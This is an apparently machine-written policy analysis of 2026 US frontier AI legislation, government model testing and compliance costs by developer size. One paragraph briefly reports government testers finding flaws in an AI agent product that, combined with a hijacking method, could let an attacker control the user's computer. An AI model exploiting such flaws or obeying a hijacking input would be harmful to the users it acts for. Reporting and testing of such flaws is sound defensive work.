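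The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn an order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the judges would not decide for themselves how dangerous the model was. Leaving that judgment to the Secretary is sensible when the Secretary has good technical evidence, but worrying otherwise.

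The evidence would often be poorest for smaller developers. An emergency order could apply to any frontier developer, but only the very large ones would have an IVO. For a mid-sized developer, the Secretary might have little more than a compliance audit and the company's own reports.

Anyone bound by an order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would be less effective for an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded the parameters could keep using them unless they knew of the order and were acting together with the developer.

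The Secretary could also do nothing. The bill has no deadline for answering an IVO's referral and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a refusal. It provides for notice to Congress within three days of an order, but not when the Secretary ignores a referral. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the referrals, which would make it harder for the Secretary to ignore one without anyone noticing.

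### The states

California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports but can't fine the developers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaking SB 53, and has to go to court to get them. None of the laws in California, New York and Illinois provides a recall power like the Commission's.

A court can still order a company to change its practices, as California is asking one to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

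Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who signed up for the federal reports could sue developers. If the US Attorney General later sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. This would give the public some protection if the federal government didn't want to enforce the law, although a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger state one.

### Proposals for the government to test models itself

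Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Developers of any model that used more than 10^26 operations in training would have to take part in the department's testing programme before deploying it, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

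The bill would require developers to take part in testing before they release a model, but it would not require the model to pass. The department would report its results to the developer and give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so blocking a model that failed would probably require another law.

The bill has no revenue or spending threshold. Its penalty for deploying a model without taking part is at least $1 million a day. The research laboratory in the earlier examples, which earns $5 million a year, would owe at least a year's revenue after five days.

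Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier model safety, with some Republican support, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain because a Republican holds the White House.

The federal government already does some testing through CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer it was working on. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

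This is a good example of what government testers can contribute, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. CAISI could not have forced the company to fix the flaws or delay the product.

### The White House framework and accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that led to a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit certain powerful models for government review before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies that month, but had not published it by 9 September.

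More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September to ask for its publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the group. The news site Semafor had reported that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The organisations argued that secrecy strengthened the largest companies and left everyone else to guess at the rules.

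The complaint seems justified. A company that knows what the reviewers will look for can prepare its documents and fix likely problems before it submits a model. A competitor that hasn't seen the framework may need several more weeks for the same review. There may be good reasons to keep particular test questions secret, but they don't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the kinds of model covered.

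On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company would:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, with controls against hacking and against help with biological or chemical weapons
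- have an internal team check that those controls work
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and see that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

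The board committee is a useful idea because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model too soon. But the accord's audit findings go to the company's own directors, not to a regulator. If the directors decided that a delay would cost too much, no official would have to learn of the problem. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

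### Private verification or government testing

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, has warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Her point applies to government testers such as CAISI as much as to private ones such as IVOs. Either can find a flaw, but someone still needs the authority to make the developer fix it.

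Governments have some expertise that private verifiers can't easily hire. A tester needs classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Britain's AISI has shown that a public body can also build some of the best hacking tests. But private organisations can usually pay more, which helps them hire the many people needed to read a company's records all year round.

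Government testing could delay releases, though the tests need not take long. AISI spent months building its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it in less than a day. A government tester can do most of that preparation before a model arrives. Models would still have to queue if several developers submitted them in the same month, and the wait would hurt developers with only one product the most. An IVO would work alongside the developer and wouldn't hold up a release, but the public might be using a dangerous model before the IVO finished assessing it.

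Public testers don't need a developer's fees, whereas an IVO that depended on those fees might be reluctant to report a danger. But public testers do have political superiors. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and make the final decision on emergency orders, while serving a president who has encouraged the industry to regulate itself. A Secretary who wanted faster AI development might be reluctant to act on a report of danger.

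Courts and legislatures can hold a public regulator to account if its rules and decisions are public. The Commission has to give a developer its findings before it imposes a fine, and the Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders, with some redactions. An IVO would answer mainly to the Under Secretary and would have broad immunity from lawsuits. The White House review is also hard to hold to account, even though the government runs it. As long as its framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have followed it or favored one company over another.

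The two approaches can work together. Private verifiers could follow the developers' day-to-day decisions, and a government laboratory could test for the most serious dangers and repeat a random sample of the verifiers' work. For smaller developers without an IVO, the laboratory could provide the independent evidence that the Secretary would otherwise lack. The laboratory would need a legal right to access their models, which the July text does not give the government.

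## What compliance costs and how the burden varies with firm size

The larger the fixed costs of publishing a framework, testing models and hiring an auditor, the harder compliance is for a smaller developer relative to a larger one. Nobody has yet measured what frontier developers spend on compliance, so the next best evidence comes from estimates of each part of the cost and studies of how similar rules affected companies in other industries.

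### What a developer pays for

The table shows a hypothetical yearly budget for a developer with two frontier models, a published framework and an annual audit. It includes only work that the developer would not do unless the law required it.

| Part | What it pays for | Yearly cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal work | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, lawyers | $4 million | Very little |
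| Testing | Evaluations, outside testers, computing | $3 million | More models |
| Security | Extra protection for model weights | $1.5 million | More offices, staff and data centres |
| Audit | The auditor's fee, staff time to answer questions | $1 million | More systems to examine |
| Management time | Release decisions, board reviews | $0.5 million | Very little |
| Total | | $10 million | |

Most of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how much the developer earns. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs the same for a model with 10,000 users as for one with 100 million. Security costs depend partly on size, because a large developer has more buildings and people to protect, but a thief may want a small developer's weights just as much.

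The audit is the only part of compliance with a published price estimate for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels and $1 million or more at the second. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The Illinois audit, which *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls "relatively modest", would probably fall near the bottom of this range.

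The extra cost also depends on what a company was doing before. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks and testing teams years before any law required them, and much of their safety spending is therefore not a cost of the law. A newcomer without a safety team would have to build one.

A newcomer may also pay more for each hour of work, because a company too small to keep a specialist busy all year has to hire outside consultants at a higher rate. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an example from California's privacy rules. State economists assumed that a company's own staff would do a risk assessment, and expected it to take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart found that outside cybersecurity consultants charged about $148 an hour, which raises the bill to $17,760.

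Developers may also owe fees to regulators. The FRONTIER Act would charge only for registration, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large frontier developers pay the full cost of administering the law "in pro rata shares", which it doesn't define. If the state's new office cost $6 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $600,000, whether its revenue was $510 million or $300 billion. If the shares were based on revenue, the smallest developer would pay almost nothing.

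### The burden formula

A simple way to compare developers is to divide the cost of compliance by what each spends on AI:

burden = (fixed cost + variable cost) ÷ AI spending

The FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold is $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a developer's size, it equals 3 per cent of annual spending for a developer at that threshold. For a developer at the threshold for very large developers, $10 billion over 36 months, it equals 0.3 per cent.

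Variable costs make the difference smaller. A developer that monitors its users for misuse, for example, has more to monitor as it grows. The last column of the next table adds a variable cost equal to 0.5 per cent of AI spending. The mid-sized developer and the market leader are the invented firms from earlier sections.

| Developer | AI spending a year | Burden, fixed cost only | Burden with variable cost |
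|---|---|---|---|
| At the lower line | $333 million | 3% | 3.5% |
| Mid-sized developer | $667 million | 1.5% | 2% |
| At the upper line | $3.3 billion | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.55% |

With the variable cost, the burden at the lower line is about four times that at the upper line, rather than ten. Very large developers would also have to pay an IVO. If that cost another $10 million, the burden at the upper line would rise to 1.1 per cent.

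Developers below the lower line would pay much less. One that spent $990 million over 36 months would only have to file transparency and incident reports, which might cost $1 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of its annual spending. If it spent $10 million more, its compliance costs would rise about tenfold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, spending on security and evaluation counts towards the $1 billion, so a developer just under the line could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly.

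The burden looks much heavier as a share of revenue. A developer with revenue of about $17 million a year could be subject to the audit, and the $10 million cost would be 60 per cent of that revenue. AI spending is usually the better measure, because such a company relies on investors' money, and investors who provide $333 million a year are unlikely to leave over $10 million. But if they do stop paying, the company can rent fewer chips, while it must still pay for the full audit.

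The burden will also change with training costs. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a single run for the largest models will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that continues. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million would then be less than 1 per cent of the cost of one run. But matching an older model becomes cheaper every year, so a fixed compliance cost becomes a larger share of training costs for developers behind the frontier. If the price of a run of 10^26 operations fell from $140 million to $20 million, the same $10 million would rise from 7 per cent of the run's cost to 50 per cent.

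The federal bill would exempt many of these followers, since few of them would spend $1 billion in three years, but the EU's rules have no such exemption.

### How security and delay could change the picture

A strict security requirement could cost more than the rest of the compliance budget combined. Current laws let developers choose how well to protect their model weights. If a regulator required every large developer to be able to withstand hackers working for a foreign government, and this added $50 million a year in specialist staff, isolated networks and guarded buildings, the fixed cost would rise to $60 million. That is 18 per cent of AI spending at the lower line and 1.8 per cent at the upper one. An 18 per cent burden might lead a company to rent space in a data centre that already met the standard, sell itself to a larger company or stop training frontier models.

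Unlike the fixed costs, the cost of delay grows with the business. Suppose a new model would bring the mid-sized developer an extra $150 million in its first year and the market leader an extra $5 billion. A four-week delay would cost the mid-sized developer about $11.5 million in sales and the market leader about $385 million. Adding the fixed $10 million gives a burden of 3.2 per cent for the mid-sized developer and 2 per cent for the market leader. Without the delay, the mid-sized developer's burden was 30 times the market leader's.

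Those figures probably understate the harm to the smaller company. The market leader's customers can keep using its older models for a month, while a company with one ageing product may permanently lose customers to a rival or run out of money while it waits. A developer that spends $667 million a year spends about $51 million in four weeks, although its staff can do other useful work in that time.

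Routine delays would come mainly from testing and writing the transparency report. A shortage of auditors would add to these delays only if legislators required a finished audit before release.

### Estimates for frontier rules

Most published estimates cover other rules, or only the paperwork.

The best-known European figures are a cost of up to €400,000 per AI system and an increase of up to 17 per cent in development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives both for the EU AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the first to Koh and colleagues (2024) and the second to Laurer and colleagues (2021).

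The 17 per cent figure comes from a study that consultants led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, prepared for the Commission's impact assessment. They estimated that for an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, five kinds of work, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, would cost €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost. Laurer and two colleagues, all from the think tank, later explained that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of this work already. The €400,000 figure seems to come mostly from the same study's highest estimate for setting up a quality-management system, about €330,000, plus a year's upkeep.

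These figures are reasonable guesses about a recruitment tool from a small software company, but they can't be scaled up to a frontier model. Seventeen per cent of a $140 million training run would be $24 million, but the study doesn't support that figure, because the cost of keeping records doesn't rise 800-fold when the cost of the model does. The original impact assessment also didn't estimate the cost of the separate duties for general-purpose models, because legislators added them after the Commission's 2021 proposal.

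The closest official American estimate comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or owned a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about safety tests and security within 30 days. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which would cost about $49,000 at Rinehart's consultant rate of $148 an hour.

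The department did not explain how it reached its estimate of 5,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which all represent technology companies, told the department that the figure was much too low. They had an interest in a high number but may well have been right. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that agencies often relied on an official's personal judgement for such estimates. One agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, before anyone could check the estimate against experience.

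The department also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because only "well-resourced technology companies" could cross the thresholds. The definition it used allowed a small business up to $47 million in revenue. The hypothetical research laboratory, with $5 million in revenue and more than $1 billion a year in AI spending, could fall within that limit. Official definitions of a small business are therefore a poor guide to which frontier developers would struggle with the cost.

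Peko Wan estimated a higher cost for the same rule, between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company. Wan heads Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments. Pundi X doesn't train frontier models, so it would not have had direct experience of complying with the rule.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the first year of the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded that official estimates were probably too low, but ChatGPT's figure is below the official 333 and Grok's is close to it. In Rinehart's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), chatbots estimated that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which still required outside audits, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Chatbots lack data on what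 frontier developers spend on compliance, and a range this wide suggests that the estimates were guesses. Rinehart calls his estimates heroic.

Even the highest of these answers, 2,810 hours, would cost only about $416,000 at $148 an hour. With a $1 million audit at the second assurance level, the total is $1.4 million, or 0.4 per cent of AI spending at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold. The hypothetical $10 million budget is much higher because it includes testing and security, which estimates of paperwork hours mostly leave out. The burden at the lower threshold is probably between 0.4 and 3 per cent of AI spending, unless regulators demand very strong security or release delays become common.

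Fiscal notes on state bills don't help much in estimating developers' costs, because they count what a bill would cost the government. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* reports that, according to California's analysis of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, costs might reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year for state agencies, which would have had to check their own systems. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites nearly $16,000 a year for each small business in California, but this figure is for the state's privacy and cybersecurity rules, and a small business that only uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53.

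The Congressional Budget Office may eventually estimate the cost of the FRONTIER Act, but it normally does this after a committee approves a bill, and no committee has approved this one. The office would then consider whether the cost to private companies exceeds a legal threshold, which CBO (2026) gives as $214 million a year. If each developer spent $10 million a year, it would take 22 developers to exceed the threshold.

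The EU's AI Office, or the states, could get better numbers fairly cheaply by asking each developer how much time and money it spent on each duty. They would also need to ask what it spent before the law took effect, or the answers would include work it was already doing.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and small listed companies

The closest precedent for an annual compliance audit is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse. It requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over its accounts, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Larger companies had to comply from late 2004. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares received repeated postponements, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from needing the auditor's opinion on controls.

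Early official estimates were far too low. In 2003 the SEC expected the managers' part to cost each company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, then surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That figure includes the auditor's fees, and the companies were large, with average revenue of $5 billion, but the gap is too big for these differences to explain all of it.

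In 2007 regulators told managers and auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to fail. The average cost fell from $2.87 million before the change to $2.33 million after it, according to the SEC's own survey, published in 2009. Some of the saving probably came from experience, since companies had already documented their controls once.

The $75 million threshold let economists separate the effect of section 404 from everything else that was happening to listed companies, because companies just above it resembled those just below it, except that they had to comply. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared the two groups and found that compliance nearly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had wanted, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

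*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies below the line also had incentives to stay there. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and kept more of their shares in the hands of insiders. A developer close to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would have a similar incentive, though few would give up a successful model to save $10 million.

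### The GDPR, apps and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, from hobbyist app developers to Google, and economists have studied its effects closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by about half. The regulation affected the whole store at once, so the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes at Google may have contributed. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because some that never appeared might have become popular.

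Venture investment also fell, at least at first. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after May 2018. The number of venture deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. The study covers only the short run, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

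In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside services, such as advertising networks and visitor statistics, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised a standard measure of market concentration by 17 per cent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising services, which regulators scrutinised most.

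For companies in general, the effect on costs was fairly small. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Frey and Presidente found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that companies stored 26 per cent less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent because data is a small part of what most companies pay for. The review describes the unequal burden on small companies as the more robust finding.

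### Compliance work by firm size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that regulation does not always weigh most on the smallest companies, although these studies might suggest that it does. The paper used detailed government data on jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014, and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, to estimate how much of each workplace's wage bill went to complying with regulations. An environmental compliance officer, for example, spends nearly the whole day on compliance, a payroll clerk spends part of it, and a cook very little.

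On average, compliance took 1.34 per cent of a company's wage bill. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell, probably because many American rules exempt small businesses. Medium-sized companies must comply but have fewer employees than large ones over whom to spread the fixed costs, and large companies can build an efficient compliance department. The study did not count spending on outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies probably rely more, so it probably understates their burden.

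The FRONTIER Act would produce a similar pattern. In the earlier examples, the burden is 0.3 per cent for a developer just below the audit threshold, 3 per cent for one just above it, and 0.8 per cent or a little more at the upper line. The burden is therefore heaviest for companies like the invented mid-sized developer, which Congress would consider large but are still small compared with Google.

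### Which comparisons carry over

Section 404 is the most useful comparison for the type of work a frontier compliance audit involves. In both, an outsider checks a company's internal controls every year, and the cost depends more on the audit's rules than on the company's sales. Section 404's history suggests that official cost estimates may be several times too low, that the first year will be the most expensive, and that a regulator can cut costs later by dropping checks that find little. Its effect on share prices is less relevant, because a company worth $75 million had much less money for an audit than a developer that spends $333 million a year on AI.

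The comparison with apps is weakest for companies that train frontier models. A hobbyist may delete a free app to avoid a week of unpaid paperwork, but a developer that has paid $140 million for a training run won't abandon the model over a $1 million audit. Even the full $10 million would add about as much to the cost of that run as a rise in chip rental from $2.00 to $2.14 an hour, and chip prices can change by more than that in a few months.

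The GDPR is much more relevant to companies that modify other firms' models. Williams and colleagues describe those who modify models as numerous, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and warn that regulation can affect the smaller ones disproportionately. Suppose the ten-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for tax questions spends $2 million a year. If the law counted it as a frontier developer, spending $150,000 on lawyers, transparency reports and an incident-reporting system would take 7.5 per cent of its budget, more than twice the share for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold. It might well drop the product, as many app developers did under the GDPR. Whether the rules cover such companies could therefore matter more to small businesses than the price of an audit.

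Compliance takes skilled staff as well as money, and both are scarce. Staff account for a quarter to half of development costs at the frontier, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and the people who can design a good test for dangerous abilities are often the same people who could improve the model. A laboratory with 150 researchers that moves ten of them to compliance loses almost 7 per cent of its research staff, even if their salaries are a small part of its spending. Ten people would be a negligible share of Google's research staff.

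*Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI progress will make some compliance tasks cheaper by automating them, though it accepts that regulation can remain costly even after many tasks are automated. Today's models could probably draft a transparency report or search test logs for missing entries. They are less useful in an interview about why a manager approved a release. If a developer uses its own model to check its own safety, the auditor must examine that process too.

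## Whether safety rules protect the largest companies from competition

A compliance cost can help a large developer that has to pay it if the cost burdens smaller competitors more. Critics of frontier AI laws call this entrenchment. They claim that the rules raise rivals' costs, that approval takes longer than a newcomer can wait, that restrictions affect open-weight models most, and that the leading companies help write the rules. Supporters reply that the laws exempt most small companies and that the cost of computing already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier development. They add that an audit can help a lesser-known company win customers, and that a disaster would bring harsher rules.

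### Higher costs for rivals

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $1 a month to what smaller developers spend on each customer and 20 cents to what the leader spends. If the smaller developers raise their monthly prices by 60 cents, the leader can do the same and earn 40 cents more per customer each month.

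A yearly audit has a different effect because it costs about the same however many customers a company has. A fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price to charge, so the leader would gain only if the audit drove a rival out or kept a new one from entering. The earlier hypothetical budget of $10 million a year is probably too small to do either, but a strict security requirement could.

Companies below the thresholds get a small advantage, since they avoid a cost that larger companies have to pay. Amodei used the exemption for smaller companies to defend Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, objected to Illinois's SB 315 despite its similar exemption. He called the bill's audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful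 AI models advances*). But the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can afford lawyers.

Kudon also argued that AI companies will soon outgrow the $500 million threshold, and that smaller companies that adapt open models could count as frontier developers. The second argument is stronger because the laws are unclear about fine-tuning. Even so, a small company that counted as a frontier developer in Illinois would not have to hire an auditor.

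### The cost of waiting

Rules that require approval before a product is sold can protect large companies more than rules that require paperwork. In 1962 Congress began requiring drugmakers to prove that a new medicine worked before they sold it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that drug regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies also lost some productivity, but their extra sales from weaker competition more than made up for it.

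An AI developer with $500 million in the bank that spends $28 million a month has about 18 months to bring a successful model to market. A six-month wait for approval would use up a third of that time and $168 million, almost 17 times the hypothetical yearly compliance budget. A leading company could keep selling its older models in the meantime.

No US law requires such approval, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it either. The executive branch has come closest to creating a licensing system. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. These restrictions hurt two of the leading companies,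 not their rivals, but a company with only one product might not have survived them.

The newsletter writer amuse argues that a shortage of licensed assessors would cause delays under the FRONTIER Act. Amuse contrasts a company with $5 billion in revenue, which can keep an assessor on retainer, with a lab of 12 engineers. But such a lab would not need an assessor, as amuse acknowledges elsewhere. The argument is stronger against Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposal for mandatory government review of the most advanced models. It also applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could stop a frontier developer of any size. As amuse points out, a small developer's investors and engineers may leave before it can win its case.

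### Restrictions on open-weight models

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries often obtain their own regulation and benefit from it. Industries want government to control substitutes for their products, as butter producers would like it to suppress margarine. An open-weight model is a substitute for a subscription to a closed one.

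Even a neutral rule can be harder for developers of open-weight models to meet, because they can't filter requests or ban a hacker's account once people have downloaded a model. If an adequacy assessment required safeguards that users could not remove, a closed model might pass while an equally capable open one failed.

Whether that would be justified depends on how much danger the open model adds. If criminals can already download something equally good at hacking, blocking a new model removes a competitor and adds little safety. If nothing comparable is available, the rule may prevent serious harm, and the closed developers' gain is a side effect. Konwinski (2026) adds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety depends on many researchers being able to find mistakes, so restricting access also makes it harder to keep models safe. This argument works well for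 research on flaws that developers can fix, but it is less persuasive when a model can help someone make a weapon, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The dispute became public in July 2026. News reports said that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and four days later 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on downloadable models and argued that such models strengthen competition. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three best-known companies that did not sign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most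 from a crackdown. The signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models and Microsoft rents chips to them.

The two sides soon became less distinct. By 2 August, OpenAI was among the letter's 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the only major company that had not signed directly. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. But OpenAI also says, in Lehane's words, that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

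Many open-weight models are trained with too little compute to fall under the safety laws. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the US threshold. A ban on Chinese models would cover Kimi K2 and its successors regardless of their training compute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

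### What smaller developers might gain

A bank considering a model from an unfamiliar company has trouble judging whether the company's safeguards are good or just well marketed. An outside audit could help, and the unfamiliar company has more to gain from one than Google does. If the mid-sized developer from the earlier examples paid $1 million for an audit and kept half of each extra dollar of sales, it would need $2 million in extra sales to break even, or 1 per cent of its revenue.

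However, a compliance audit mostly covers catastrophic risk, which is not the bank's main worry. A voluntary audit designed around customers' concerns would probably help a developer sell more models than the audit Illinois requires. There is little evidence yet on whether AI audits help developers win customers.

Events in 2026 further support the argument that a disaster would bring harsher rules. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Broadband Breakfast reported. The next week, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation and stronger federal oversight. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena.

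Representative Pramila Jayapal then proposed that every AI company should need a federal charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A start-up would therefore need permission to operate, a much heavier burden than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But the proposal would also stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. That would hurt Google and Amazon more than an independent start-up, so harsher rules would not necessarily favour the largest companies.

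None of these proposals has become law. The argument also supports only rules that make a disaster less likely, because small developers that paid for a useless audit would still face the crackdown after the next incident.

### Who supports which rules

Stigler's theory also explains why leading companies might get the rules they want. A few companies with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than thousands of customers or future competitors who would each lose a little. The reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, so the industry would put up less resistance to a federal version. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which aligned state laws lead to a national standard.

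Other parts of the industry fought the Illinois law. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress argued that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audits don't begin until 2028 and that the law would encourage people to develop those methods. This answers the objection about timing, but the first audits could still be poor.

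OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the sponsors' earlier draft a "constructive starting point" and welcomed further discussion. *What They’re Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, presents a "broad coalition" in favour of the bill, but several members of that coalition wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

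| Who | Position | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Testified for Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | Schweikert |
| American Innovators Network and TechNet | Objected to SB 315's audits | May 2026 | Schweikert |
| NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress | Opposed SB 315 | Before it became law in July 2026 | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights |
| TechNet | Welcomed debate on the FRONTIER Act without endorsing it | July 2026 | TechNet |
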